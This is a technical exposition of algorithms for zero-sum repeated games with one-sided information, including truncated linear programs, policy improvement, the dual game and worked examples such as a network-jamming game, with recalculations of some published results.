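A linear program for a whole discounted game would have infinitely many unknowns, and Li and Shamma point out that computing the game's exact value is a non-convex problem. They approximate the value by cutting the game off after a finite number of stages.

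At each stage, the informed player does the following:

1. Solve the linear program for the present stage and the next *N* stages, with the current belief as the prior and each *L*(*h*) multiplied by the discounted weight of its stage.
2. Draw a row from the program's first mixture for the true state.
3. Update the belief with that mixture, and start again at the next stage.

The informed player uses only the first move of each plan because the cut-off distorts the later ones. In Game A, a plan for a few stages ends with the greedy move, which reveals the state, because the plan has no later stages in which hiding it would help. The real game continues, so the player still has a reason to hide the state. Replanning at every stage keeps the end of the plan equally far away, so the informed player never reaches it.

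The resulting strategy depends only on the state and the belief. The constraints Li and Shamma print for the discounted program omit the prior weights *p^k*, which are needed, as in the program above. Without them, the program would give twice the correct value when two states are equally likely, and the values Li and Shamma report are not doubled.

### How much the cut-off can cost

Let *c_N*(*p*) be the value of the discounted game if play stops after *N* stages and each stage keeps its original weight. The first *N* stages have total weight 1 − (1 − λ)^*N*. By the argument given earlier for the discounted equation, adding a stage at the front multiplies the largest gap between *c_N* and the true value *v*_λ by at most 1 − λ. Since *c*_0 is 0, the largest gap after *N* stages, *D*, is at most (1 − λ)^*N* times the largest absolute value of *v*_λ.

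Let *g*(*p*) be the payoff that the plan-again strategy guarantees, and let *E* be the largest gap between *g* and *v*_λ. We bound *E* in three steps.

- The gap between *v*_λ and *c*_{*N*+1} is at most (1 − λ)*D*.
- With the strategy's mixture, the present payoff plus 1 − λ times the average of *c_N* at the new beliefs is *c*_{*N*+1}. The same expression with *g* in place of *c_N* is *g* itself. The gap between *c*_{*N*+1} and *g* is therefore at most 1 − λ times the gap between *c_N* and *g*, which is at most *D* + *E*.
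- Adding the two gives *E* ≤ (1 − λ)*D* + (1 − λ)(*D* + *E*).

Solving for *E* gives Li and Shamma's bound,

*E* ≤ 2(1 − λ)*D*/λ ≤ (2(1 − λ)^(*N*+1)/λ) × (largest absolute value of *v*_λ).

The journal version, *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Information Repeated Games* (2020), states that the worst-case loss shrinks to zero exponentially.

A simpler bound holds if no payoff is negative, which the informed player can always arrange by adding a constant to every payoff. An extra stage then never lowers the value, so *c*_{*N*+1} is at least *c_N*. Substituting *c_N* into the strategy's equation gives *c*_{*N*+1}, and repeating the substitution gives a nondecreasing sequence of functions that converges to *g*. The strategy therefore guarantees at least *c*_{*N*+1}, the value that the program computes at the first stage.

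### The network game with discounting

Li and Shamma apply the method to the network game with λ = 0.7, so the first stage has 70 percent of the weight, the second 21 percent and the third about 6 percent. With *N* = 4, the cut-off value is highest at the prior 1/2, where it is 2.24. They predict a payoff between 1.96 and 2.59.

The paper's formulas give a much narrower range. The weight beyond the fourth stage is 0.3^4 = 0.0081, so the true value lies between 2.24/1.0081 = 2.22 and 2.24/0.9919 = 2.26. The error factor is 2 × 0.3^5/0.7 = 0.0069, so the network can guarantee at least 0.9931 × 2.22, or about 2.21. The same factor applies to the attacker's approximate strategy, which holds the payoff to at most 1.0069 × 2.26, or about 2.27.

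The exact value at the prior 1/2 is 2.25. The network achieves it by using the high-capacity channel with certainty at the first stage. It earns 5/2 at that stage and 5/3 at every later one, for a total of 0.7 × 5/2 + 0.3 × 5/3 = 2.25. The attacker can hold the network to this value by blocking each channel with probability 1/2 at the first stage, then at every later stage blocking the channel that the network used first with probability 2/3 and otherwise watching. If the network tries to mislead this attacker by starting with the low-capacity channel, it earns at most 0.7 × 3/2 + 0.3 × 11/3 = 2.15.

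The network hides part of its private information when three stages count equally, but reveals all of it at once when the first stage counts for 70 percent. The same calculation shows that immediate revelation is best whenever λ is at least 2/3. In this example the cut-off method finds the optimal first move and loses nothing at the prior 1/2.

Li and Shamma simulated the discounted game 100 times and got an average payoff of 2.35, which is inside their printed range but outside the corrected one. Chance could easily explain the gap. The first-stage payoff is 1 or 4 with equal probability, so the average of 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.1.

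### The cost of patience

The bound is good only when players are impatient. For a game with two states and two rows, the table shows how many stages each program must cover to bring Li and Shamma's bound below 1 percent of the largest value.

| Weight of the present stage (λ) | Stages in each program | Unknowns in each program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 155 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 2,555 |
| 0.3 | 19 | about 2.6 million |
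| 0.1 | 73 | about 5 × 10^22 |

The strategy may do much better than the bound guarantees. In Game A with λ = 0.1 and a prior of 1/2, a player who plans for only the present stage makes the greedy move and guarantees 0.05. A player who plans for two stages tosses a fair coin instead, and because the belief stays at 1/2, they toss it again at every later stage. This guarantees 1/4. Li and Shamma's bound for the two-stage plan allows an error of more than sixteen times the largest value, so it is too loose to show that the strategy performs well. A player cannot know in advance that the strategy will beat the bound without some other estimate of the value.

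One way to solve a long game is to divide it into short windows. Orpa and Li (2020), in *LP Formulations of sufficient statistic based strategies*, do this for games in which both players have changing private information. They prove a bound on the loss and test the method on the jamming of underwater sensor networks. For a player with a permanent secret, however, dividing the game this way can reduce the payoff. If the informed player in Game A solved each three-stage window as a complete game, they would make the greedy move at the end of the first window and earn nothing afterwards. Planning again at every stage avoids this but requires solving more linear programs.

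*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) works with beliefs directly instead of planning over sequences. It studies discounted games in which one player sees everything except the opponent's current move. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value at every belief, and improves them by solving one-stage linear programs at selected beliefs, with the current bound in place of the value of the remaining game. The gap between the two bounds shows how far the result can be from optimal, and this estimate does not depend on λ alone.

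With continuous moves, a sequence program cannot be written down, because a player has infinitely many moves to choose from at each stage. Ghimire and colleagues rely on the result that, in their games of motion, the informed player never needs to randomize among more moves than there are states. With two possible targets, each point in the tree of play therefore has at most two branches, however many directions a drone can fly in. Ten time steps give at most 1,024 final branches. This limit doesn't depend on the number of available moves, but it doubles with each further time step.

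A patient player therefore needs a method whose computation does not grow with the horizon. *Policy improvement* meets this need by optimizing only the current stage and assuming a simple baseline strategy for all later stages.

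## Improving on a strategy that reveals nothing

Policy improvement comes from dynamic programming, the theory of choosing actions one stage at a time. A player starts from a simple strategy, the *baseline*, and calculates its payoff from every position. The player then finds the current move that would be best if they followed the baseline from the next stage on. The resulting payoff is at least the baseline's, because the baseline's own move is one of the options.

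Jones and Shamma (2012), in *Policy improvement for repeated zero-sum games with asymmetric information*, applied the idea to repeated games with an informed player, and Jones's 2013 thesis applied it to security problems. Their baseline strategy ignores the state, needs no planning, and guarantees *u*(*p*) at every stage when the belief is *p*. Policy improvement values every later stage at only what this baseline would earn there, whereas the cut-off method gives no value to stages beyond its horizon.

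### One improvement or many

Suppose that *m* stages remain after the present one and the belief is *p*. In each state *k*, the informed player draws a row *a* and a private signal *s* together, with probability *x^k*(*a*, *s*). Let *P*(*a*, *s*) be the total probability of the pair, and let *p*_{*a*,*s*} be the belief of someone who saw both. The player chooses the probabilities *x* to maximize

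min over *b* of *r*(*p*, *b*) + *m* × (sum over *a* and *s* of *P*(*a*, *s*) *u*(*p*_{*a*,*s*})).

The first part is the payoff of the present stage, which depends only on the rows. The second part is the payoff from following the baseline afterwards.

Under *one-time* policy improvement, the player solves this problem once, at the start. They play the row they drew, and from the second stage on they ignore the state and play the optimal mixed move for the averaged matrix *M*(*p*_{*a*,*s*}). Under *perpetual* policy improvement, they solve the problem again at every stage, with the new belief and one fewer stage left. At the last stage *m* is 0, so they play the one-stage game as well as possible. Jones bases the method on model predictive control, an engineering technique in which a controller plans ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

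The signal is needed because one row cannot always show which of several mixtures the player will follow from now on. The opponent never sees the signal, but the formula computes the value of future play as if they did, which is cautious for the reason given earlier for hidden messages.

For the discounted game, the player multiplies the first part by λ, replaces *m* with 1 − λ, and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged.

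### The guarantee

Both versions guarantee an average of at least cav *u*(*p*) per stage. To prove this for one-time improvement, it is enough to find one *x* for which the formula totals (*m* + 1) cav *u*(*p*), because the player picks the best *x*.

The splitting strategy for long games is such a choice, with the draw of the target belief *q_s* as the signal *s*. It earns at least cav *u*(*p*) in the present stage against any column. Given *s*, the row reveals nothing more about the state, so the belief after seeing both *s* and the row is still *q_s*, and each of the *m* later stages is also worth cav *u*(*p*).

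The bound for perpetual improvement follows by induction on the number of stages left. With one stage left, perpetual and one-time improvement are the same. Suppose that with *m* stages left, perpetual improvement guarantees at least *m* cav *u* from every belief. With *m* + 1 stages left, both versions make the same first draw. Over the remaining *m* stages, one-time improvement earns *m* *u*(*p*_{*a*,*s*}) from the baseline, while perpetual improvement earns at least *m* cav *u*(*p*_{*a*,*s*}), which is never smaller. Perpetual improvement therefore does at least as well as one-time improvement, and so guarantees at least (*m* + 1) cav *u*.

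The guarantee also limits the player's loss from not computing the best strategy. No strategy guarantees more than *v_n*, which by Aumann and Maschler's bound is at most *M*/√*n* above cav *u* when there are two equally likely states, where *M* is the largest absolute payoff. In a game of 100 stages, either version is therefore within *M*/10 per stage of the optimum.

Jones proves that the performance bounds are tight, as Games B and C illustrate. From an even prior, the value of Game B is exactly cav *u* at every length, and so is the value of Game C when it has two or more stages, so policy improvement cannot earn more than its guarantee in either game.

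### Game A from an even prior

In Game A, *u* is concave, so the row is the only signal the player needs. At belief 1/2, the best tilt of the coin towards the greedy move is the one calculated earlier, 1/(4*m*), for a total gain of 1/(16*m*). With *n* = *m* + 1 stages, one-time improvement averages

1/4 + 1/(16*n*(*n* − 1)).

With two stages, the tilt is 1/4, so the player chooses Top with probability 3/4 in α and 1/4 in β. The player earns 3/8 in the first stage, and the belief moves to 3/4 or 1/4. Playing the baseline in the second stage then earns 3/16, for a total of 9/16. A perpetual improver makes the same first move but plays greedily in the last stage, earning 1/4 at either belief, for a total of 5/8.

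With three stages, the first tilt is 1/8. The first stage earns 5/16, and the belief becomes 5/8 or 3/8. When the belief is 5/8, a perpetual improver solves the problem again, now with one stage left after this one. They play Top with probability 9/16 in α and Bottom with probability 15/16 in β, which earns 45/128 against either column. The final greedy stage adds 38/128 on average. The total is 123/128, while the table gives averages per stage.

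| Strategy | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin at every stage | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Make the greedy move at the first stage | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| One-time improvement | 0.28125 | 0.260 |
| Perpetual improvement | 0.3125 | 0.320 |
| Security strategy | 0.375 | 0.333 |

Perpetual improvement falls well short in the two-stage game because the baseline undervalues the secret. At belief 1/2, the last stage is worth 1/2 to a player who has revealed nothing, since they can play greedily when the opponent has no later stage in which to use what the move reveals. The baseline earns only 1/4 there. A player who relies on that figure values the secret at half its true worth and reveals too much of it at the first stage.

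A better baseline fixes this. It ignores the state until the final stage and then plays the one-stage game as well as possible, so over *m* stages it earns (*m* − 1) *u*(*p*) + *v*_1(*p*). Computing *v*_1 takes only one small linear program per belief. Improving on this baseline in the two-stage game gives the optimum, 0.375, because after the first stage the baseline's value is exactly the value of the one stage left.

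The difference between one-time and perpetual improvement grows in longer games. With ten stages, one-time improvement adds 1/144 to a total of 2.5. Perpetual improvement gains roughly 1/(16*m*) at every stage, so its total gain grows like (ln *n*)/16, as fast as the gain of the security strategy.

### The claim of a constant-size linear program

Jones reports that the improved strategy can be found with a linear program whose size does not grow with the length of the game. Part of this is easy to accept, because the player repeats one mixed move after the present stage. All the later stages can therefore merge into a single stage that counts *m* times, and the program only has to describe two stages.

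The difficulty is describing a player who uses the state at the first of these stages and ignores it at the second. The program equates two ways of randomizing. In a *mixed strategy*, the player draws a complete plan at random before the game and follows it. In a *behaviour strategy*, the player draws at random at each stage, with probabilities that depend on what they know at that point. Linear programs handle mixed strategies easily because the payoff is linear in the probabilities of the plans, but policy improvement requires a behaviour strategy.

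Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 when mixed and behaviour strategies are interchangeable. As *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states the theorem, a player has *perfect recall* exactly when every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches each point of the game with the same probability. Perfect recall means that the player never forgets anything they knew or did. For the purposes of the program, a player who must ignore the state after the first stage has forgotten it, and so lacks perfect recall.

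Two plans for Game A show how the equivalence fails. In both, the later rows may depend on the first row but not on the state.

| Plan | First row in α | First row in β | All later rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | Bottom | Repeat the first row |
| 2 | Bottom | Top | Play the other row |

Suppose the player tosses a fair coin to choose between the plans. In either state the first row is Top half the time, so it reveals nothing and the belief stays at 1/2. In α the later rows are always Top, because plan 1 repeats Top and plan 2 switches away from Bottom. In β they are always Bottom. Neither plan uses the state after the first stage, but the mixture uses it fully, because the player knows both the plan and the first row, which together determine the state.

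The program's opponent makes one choice for all the later stages, after seeing only the first row. Against such an opponent, the mixture earns 1/4 at the first stage and 1/2 at every later one. The program would therefore calculate the informed player's average payoff as 1/2 − 1/(4*n*), which approaches 1/2 in a long game. The true long-run value is cav *u*, or 1/4. A real opponent also sees the second row, learns the state from it, and gives up nothing from the third stage on. Against that opponent, the mixture guarantees a total of 3/4 over the whole game. With ten stages, this is 0.075 per stage, compared with 0.475 in the program's calculation and 0.25 from tossing a coin.

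The flaw does no harm in a two-stage game, because the opponent has only one later choice to make. The program returns the value of the game, 3/8 per stage, so a test on a two-stage example would not have exposed the flaw.

The correct problem is harder because the probability of a first row and the probability of a later row multiply, so the payoff is no longer linear in the unknowns and the problem is not a linear program. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) connects games with imperfect recall to polynomial optimization for this reason. Koller and Megiddo (1992) proved that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve many problems for which no fast method is known. They also showed that the player's best behaviour strategy may require irrational probabilities.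 Their hardness result is for games with imperfect recall in general, and policy improvement is one of the milder cases. With two states, the player maximizes a concave function of a few probabilities, so a search by small steps can find the maximum.

### A repair with a grid of beliefs

Gilpin and Sandholm computed cav *u* using a grid that fixes the possible target beliefs in advance. The following repair extends that grid by adding the payoff of the current stage. This extension is not from the literature.

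First choose a grid of beliefs, and compute *u*(*g*) at each grid point *g* with a small linear program. These numbers do not depend on the length of the game. Then let *w*(*a*, *g*) be the total probability that the player plays row *a* now and the belief afterwards is *g*. The probability that the state is *k* as well is *w*(*a*, *g*) *g^k*. The program is:

maximize *L* + *m* × (sum over *a* and *g* of *w*(*a*, *g*) *u*(*g*)), subject to

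- *L* ≤ sum over *a*, *g* and *k* of *w*(*a*, *g*) *g^k* *M^k*(*a*, *b*) for every column *b*;
- sum over *a* and *g* of *w*(*a*, *g*) *g^k* = *p^k* for every state *k*;
- *w*(*a*, *g*) ≥ 0 for every *a* and *g*.

Everything is linear in the weights *w*(*a*, *g*), the only unknowns, because the beliefs *g* are fixed. In state *k*, the player draws the pair (*a*, *g*) with probability *w*(*a*, *g*) *g^k* / *p^k*. This is the splitting formula with the grid point *g* as the signal. The player plays *a* now and the optimal mixed move for *M*(*g*) later.

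The player can guarantee the maximum, since this strategy uses the state only in the first draw. The program cannot reproduce the mixture of plans above, because its later payoff is *u*(*g*), which is computed for a player who ignores the state and an opponent who knows that the belief is *g*.

The number of later stages appears only as the coefficient *m*, so the program is the same size however many stages remain. With two states, two rows, two columns and a grid of hundredths, it has 203 unknowns and four constraints besides the requirement that the weights be non-negative. For thirty stages, the sequence program in the last section has over five billion unknowns.

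Restricting beliefs to a grid loses some accuracy. With two states, the informed player replaces each ideal belief with its two neighbours on the grid, in proportions that keep the average the same. Each row keeps its probability in each state, so there is no loss in the current stage. If the grid points are 1/*C* apart, the loss in each later stage is at most *R*/(2*C*), where *R* is the largest difference between the two states' payoffs for the same pair of moves. In Game A with *C* = 100, this bound is 0.005 per stage. The actual loss is at most 0.000025, because *u* is smooth and a small spread of the belief hardly lowers the average of *u*.

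The prior should always be one of the grid points. The weights can then represent the baseline, so the program never does worse than ignoring the state. For a perpetual improver, this holds automatically after the first stage because every new belief is a grid point.

The program also works with other baselines. The player can replace *m* *u*(*g*) with (*m* − 1) *u*(*g*) + *v*_1(*g*), the value of the baseline that plays greedily at the last stage, or with the program's own result at *g* for a game of *m* stages, built up from *v*_1 one stage at a time. The second choice turns the program into the recursive formula on a grid, and its result is the best strategy whose beliefs stay on the grid. For thirty stages and a grid of hundredths, this requires solving about 3,000 programs of 203 unknowns each. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the game.

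The repair is practical only for games with two, three or perhaps four states, because the number of grid points grows too quickly with the number of states, as it does when computing cav *u*.

### The thesis's security game

Jones's thesis applies the method to a security game in which one side knows the state. The informed player's payoffs in this game are as follows.

| Informed player's move | Payoffs in state α (Left, Right) | Payoffs in state β (Left, Right) |
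|---|---|---|
| Top | 23, 375 | −6, −28 |
| Bottom | −92, 69 | 128, −20 |

Top is better in α and Bottom is better in β, whichever column the opponent picks. The next table gives the recomputed averages per stage for the two-stage game with an even prior.

| Strategy | Average per stage |
|---|---|
| Ignore the state | 18 |
| Make the greedy move at once | 38.5 |
| One-time improvement | about 45 |
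| Perpetual improvement | about 53 |
| Security strategy | about 63 |
| Long-run value, cav *u* | about 35 |

An informed player who ignores the state faces an averaged matrix with rows (8.5, 173.5) and (18, 24.5). Their best strategy is to play Bottom forever, which earns 18 per stage because the opponent answers with Left. A greedy player earns 75.5 at the first stage against Left, but the opponent then knows the state. The second stage is worth 23 in α and −20 in β, or 1.5 on average, so the greedy player earns 77 over the two stages, or 38.5 per stage.

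For one-time improvement on a grid of tenths, the program has the player choose Top with probability 3/4 in α and never in β. The opponent's better reply is Left, and the player earns 61.1 in the first stage. Top has probability 3/8 and reveals α, where the second stage is worth 23. Bottom has probability 5/8 and lowers the belief in α to 0.2, where *u* is 31.8. Weighting the second-stage values by these probabilities gives a total of 61.1 + 8.6 + 19.9 = 89.6, or 44.8 per stage.

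A perpetual improver plays the last stage greedily instead, which is worth 59 at belief 0.2. This raises the total to 106.6 and the average to 53.3. On a finer grid, the first probability of Top in α becomes 0.735, which barely changes the one-time average but raises the perpetual average to 54.2. The total from one-time improvement is nearly flat around its optimum, so small changes in the first move hardly affect it, but they noticeably change the payoff available to a greedy last stage.

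With the better baseline, which plays greedily at the end, the grid of tenths gives 63.2. The exact optimum is 63.4, and the informed player reaches it by playing Top with probability 51/88 (about 0.58) in α and never in β.

The thesis gives 27 for one-time improvement and 23 for the long run, but neither figure can be right. The following strategy guarantees about 35 per stage in a game of any length. In α, the player tosses a coin before the game and plays Top forever if it lands heads. On tails, and always in β, they play Top with probability 0.305 at every stage without using the state. The state is α and the coin lands heads with probability 1/4, in which case the player earns at least 23 per stage. Otherwise the belief in α is 1/3, and the mixture earns 39.1 against either column. The average is 1/4 × 23 + 3/4 × 39.1 = 35.1, so the long-run value cannot be 23. The figure of 27 is also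 too low, because the thesis's own guarantee is that one-time improvement always earns at least cav *u*.

The printed figures are too low, and confusing the two kinds of randomization does not explain why. A program with that flaw gives too high a figure in long games and the true value, 63.4 here, in a two-stage game. Something else went wrong, perhaps in the data or the solver's input.

This game also shows that, as with the long-run strategy, no linear program built by arithmetic from its payoffs can find the one-time strategy exactly, whatever its size. Setting the derivative of the one-time total to zero gives a quadratic equation with whole-number coefficients for the belief after Bottom. The discriminant is not a perfect square, so the solution, about 0.20925, is irrational. The best probability of Top in α is then irrational too, and no other first move is equally good. A grid can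 still come as close to the exact answer as the player likes.

### Checks on a computed strategy

The errors in this section and the last came from published work whose theorems are correct. Anyone who did not trust the program's own objective could have found them all by hand or with a few lines of code. The following checks apply to any computed strategy for the informed player.

1. Set every payoff to 1 and run the program. The average must come out as 1. The discounted program that Li and Shamma print, which omits the prior weights, returns 2 when there are two states. A program that passes this test can still be wrong about how the opponent learns.

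2. Recompute the beliefs from the printed strategy. The probabilities of each row and signal must average back to the prior. Where a strategy is supposed to ignore the state from some stage on, compare its mixtures state by state after each history. The mixture of two plans in Game A fails here at once, since after a first Top the player in α goes on with Top and the player in β with Bottom.

3. Work out the guarantee separately. Fix the strategy, let a Bayesian opponent pick the cheapest column after every history, and add up the payoffs. In the discounted game, this means solving the discounted equation with the strategy's own mixtures in place of the maximum, either by repeated substitution or, sometimes, by hand. For perpetual improvement in Game A, the guarantee has the form κ*p*(1 − *p*), apart from rare plays in which the belief comes close to 0 or 1. With λ = 0.1 and an even prior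 it comes to about 0.257, against 0.2507 for one-time improvement and 0.25 for the coin.

4. Compare the result with a floor. No improved strategy may guarantee less than the baseline, and one produced by policy improvement may not guarantee less than cav *u*. With two states, a rough graph of *u* and a ruler are enough to find cav *u* to within a few percent. The figures of 27 and 23 in the security game fail this check.

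5. Compare it with a ceiling. The value per stage never rises as a game gets longer, so the value of a short game limits every longer one. In Game A the three-stage game is worth 1/3 per stage. A program that promises 0.475 for ten stages is promising something that no strategy can deliver.

6. Look for a strategy of the uninformed player that holds the payoff to the same level. If there is one, both strategies are optimal, and if the two levels differ, the gap bounds the loss. Li and Shamma solve a separate linear program for the attacker in the three-stage network game, and its answer, 6.57, meets the network's guarantee. In the security game, the uninformed player can start with Left, repeat Left after Top, and play Left with probability 0.673 after Bottom. The informed player then earns at most 46 over the two stages in α and at most 207.6 in β. The average is 126.8, or 63.4 per stage,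 which confirms the optimum in the table.

7. Run the program on games with known answers. Game A is worth 3/8 per stage with two stages and 1/3 with three. Game B is worth 0 at every length, and Game C falls from 2 to 1 when a second stage is added. It pays to include at least one game of three or more stages, because some errors, such as the confusion of mixed and behaviour strategies, disappear when there are only two.

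Simulation comes last in the list because playing two computed strategies against each other checks only the arithmetic for that pair, as in the network game. It is more useful when the opponent replies to the informed player's actual strategy, as in the third check, because an average payoff clearly below the guarantee is then evidence of an error.

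## What the uninformed player can use instead

The uninformed player cannot compute the belief, because that requires knowing the informed player's strategy. They can only assume a strategy and update on that assumption. As Laraki and Sorin point out, the uninformed player therefore cannot use the recursive formula to construct a security strategy.

### Replying to the wrong strategy

Suppose the uninformed player in a ten-stage Game A assumes that the informed player makes the greedy move at the first stage, which reveals the state, and then tosses a coin at every later stage. The uninformed player's best reply is to play Right from the second stage on after a first Top, and Left after a first Bottom. An informed player who expects this reply can open with the other row. In state α they play Bottom, the opponent concludes that the state is β and plays Left from then on, and Top earns 1 at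 each of the nine remaining stages. In state β they open with Top, the opponent plays Right from then on, and Bottom earns 1 at each of those stages. The informed player averages 9/10 per stage, although the value of the ten-stage game is at most 9/28, the value of the four-stage game.

The martingale property limits how far the informed player can mislead an opponent who knows their strategy, but not one who has the strategy wrong. In this example the opponent becomes certain of the false state, and no later row changes their mind, because the assumed coin tosses carry no information.

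A more sensible assumption about the informed player's strategy can fail too. In the infinitely repeated Game A, tossing a fair coin at every stage is a security strategy for the informed player. If the uninformed player assumes this strategy, their belief stays at 1/2 forever. They expect to lose 1/4 per stage whichever column they choose, so mixing Left and Right equally is a best reply. But the informed player can then make the greedy move at every stage and earn 1/2 per stage, twice the value of the game.

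### Keeping an account for each state

The uninformed player knows the matrices and their own mixtures, and they see every row. They can therefore work out how much the rows so far would have earned in each state. If they play the mixture *y* and the informed player plays row *a*, they concede, in state *k*, an expected payoff of

*M^k*(*a*, *y*) = sum over *b* of *y*(*b*) *M^k*(*a*, *b*).

Adding up these amounts over the stages gives a vector with one total for each state. Only the total for the true state counts, but the uninformed player doesn't know which state that is, so they have to keep all the totals low.

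The uninformed player can start with an *allowance*, the most they are prepared to concede in each state over the whole game, and subtract each concession from it. In the two-stage Game A with an even prior, the allowance can be 3/4 in each state. The player mixes the columns equally at the first stage, which gives the following accounts.

| | State α | State β |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance at the start | 3/4 | 3/4 |
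| Left after a first Top | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Left after a first Bottom | 3/4 | 1/4 |

(In the table, "Left" means "remaining", not the left-hand column.) At the last stage, playing the left-hand column with probability *z* concedes at most *z* in α and 1 − *z* in β. To stay within the allowance, the player must choose *z* = 1/4 after a first Top and *z* = 3/4 after a first Bottom. This is the security strategy described earlier, which cannot be derived from the belief alone.

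### The dual game

Bernard De Meyer introduced the *dual game* in 1996 to find out which allowances a player can keep. It differs from the original game in two ways. The informed player, rather than chance, chooses the state, and at the end gives up a fixed amount *z^k* that depends on that state. The uninformed player knows the vector *z* but not the state.

The informed player chooses whichever state lets them exceed *z^k* by the most. The value of the *n*-stage dual game, *W_n*(*z*), measured as a total over all stages, is therefore the smallest upper bound on the overrun that the uninformed player can guarantee in every state at once. If *W_n*(*z*) is zero or less, the uninformed player can keep to the allowance *z*.

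Two formulas link this value to the value of the original game. Write *p*·*z* for the average allowance, the sum of *p^k* *z^k* over the states. Then

*W_n*(*z*) = max over *p* of [ *n* *v_n*(*p*) − *p*·*z* ],

*n* *v_n*(*p*) = min over *z* of [ *W_n*(*z*) + *p*·*z* ].

For the first formula, suppose the informed player draws the state with probabilities *p* and the opponent knows *p*. They are playing the original game with prior *p*, except that the informed player gives up *p*·*z* on average. The informed player picks the best *p*. Letting the opponent know *p* doesn't reduce the payoff the informed player can guarantee, because in a finite game they can guarantee the value even against an opponent who knows their whole strategy.

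Sorin proves the second formula from the uninformed player's side. A security strategy in the dual game concedes at most *z^k* + *W_n*(*z*) in each state *k*. Averaging over the prior shows that the value of the original game is at most *p*·*z* + *W_n*(*z*) for every *z*. Equality holds when *z^k* is the most that a security strategy for the original game concedes in state *k*. The average *p*·*z* is then *n* *v_n*(*p*), and *W_n*(*z*) is at most zero because the same strategy, used in the dual game, never concedes more than *z^k* in state *k*.

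The uninformed player can therefore find a *z* that reaches the minimum in the second formula and play a security strategy for the dual game with that *z*. This strategy is also a security strategy in the original game. The player needs the prior only to choose *z*.

With two states, the best *z* comes from a straight line that touches the graph of *n* *v_n* at the prior and never goes below it. The entries of *z* are the line's heights at the two ends of the graph, where one state is certain. In the two-stage Game A, the graph has a corner at 1/2, and many such lines touch it there. The allowances (1, 1/2), (3/4, 3/4) and (1/2, 1) are all optimal at that prior, and each averages 3/4.

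### Why the vector is enough

The dual game has its own recursive formula:

*W*_{*n*+1}(*z*) = min over *y* of the max over *a* of *W_n*(*z* − *M*(*a*, *y*)),

where *M*(*a*, *y*) is the vector of concessions *M^k*(*a*, *y*). With no stages left, *W*_0(*z*) is the largest of the numbers −*z^k*.

The dual game can be solved one stage at a time. Some security strategy of the uninformed player ignores their own past columns, so we need only consider such strategies. The informed player's best reply is to choose one state and one sequence of rows. Their payoff is the total concession in that state along that sequence, minus the state's allowance. After the first row *a*, the first concession is a known number for every state. Subtracting it from the allowance leaves an *n*-stage dual game with allowance *z* − *M*(*a*, *y*). The uninformed player can plan for each first row separately, so they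 pick the *y* that minimizes the informed player's payoff from the best first row.

The uninformed player therefore faces the same problem after any two histories that leave the same allowance and the same number of stages. The remaining allowance is a sufficient statistic for this player, who can calculate it without knowing anything about the informed player's strategy.

Adding the same amount to every entry lowers *W_n* by that amount and leaves the best mixture unchanged, so only the differences between entries affect how the uninformed player should play. With two states there is only one difference, so the uninformed player can choose moves using a single number, as the informed player does.

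In the discounted game, the update also rescales the allowance, because the remaining stages have a total weight of only 1 − λ. After the mixture *y* and the row *a*, the new allowance is

(*z* − λ*M*(*a*, *y*)) / (1 − λ).

The discounted dual value satisfies the formula above with this update and with the future value multiplied by 1 − λ. The uninformed player then needs to track only the current allowance, not the stage number.

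A belief can jump from 1/2 to certainty in one move, but the allowance changes by at most one stage's payoff. In a long game each change is tiny compared with the total, so the allowance moves almost smoothly. Sorin describes how Rida Laraki used this to treat the dual game as a differential game, which gives another proof that the value tends to cav *u*.

### The attacker in the network game

Li and Shamma find the uninformed player's strategy in an *n*-stage game with one linear program. Its unknowns are the mixture *y_h* after each sequence *h* of the informed player's rows, and a number *L^k* for each state, which is the worst total concession in that state. The program is:

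minimize the sum of *p^k* *L^k* over the states, subject to

- for every state *k* and every complete sequence of *n* rows, the total of the concessions *M^k*(*a*, *y_h*) along the sequence is at most *L^k*;
- each mixture *y_h* consists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

The program is linear because the concessions of different stages add up, and each depends on only one mixture. The numbers *L^k* in the solution are an optimal starting allowance.

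In the three-stage network game, where the attacker must guess which of two channels has the higher capacity, this program has 23 unknowns and 44 constraints. The starting allowance is 46/7, or about 6.57, in each state. The table shows the attacker's strategy after histories that begin with channel 1. It also shows the remaining allowances, recomputed here from the update rule. The entries for histories that begin with channel 2 are the same with the channels exchanged. The figures are rounded.

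| Channels used so far | Allowance if channel 1 is high | Allowance if channel 2 is high | Block channel 1 | Block channel 2 | Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.57 | 6.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.07 | 5.07 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.68 | 3.61 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 1, 2 | 2.54 | 2.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 |

After the network uses channel 1 on its first move, the attacker becomes only slightly more likely to block it. If the attacker treated that move as strong evidence that channel 1 is the better channel, it would block channel 1 much more often, and the network could gain by starting with the worse channel.

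After two uses of channel 1, the attacker can concede only 1.68 more if that channel is high. Even an attacker who knew channel 1 was high could not hold the last stage below 5/3, or about 1.67, so they must play almost as if they knew it. If channel 2 is high, they can still concede 3.61. They mostly block channel 1 and otherwise watch, because blocking channel 2 would concede a lot if channel 1 is high.

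After the network has used each channel once, its belief is 1/2 and it plays the same way regardless of the order. The attacker, however, blocks channel 1 with probability 0.49 after the order 1, 2 and 0.51 after the order 2, 1, because the attacker's losses so far in each state differ slightly between the two orders.

### The discounted version

For the discounted game, Li and Shamma cut the game off, as they do for the informed player. The uninformed player:

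1. solves the linear program for the first *N* stages, with discounted weights, and takes the numbers *L^k* as the starting allowance;
2. solves a second program, for *N* + 1 stages, that minimizes the largest overrun above the current allowance, and plays its first mixture;
3. sees the informed player's row, updates the allowance, and returns to step 2.

Li and Shamma call the vector a regret and record it with the opposite sign. With λ = 0.7 and *N* = 4, their attacker in the network game starts from (−2.24, −2.24), which is an allowance of 2.24 in each state, compared with the exact 2.25 for the endless game. The shortfall is the same in both states, so it does not affect play.

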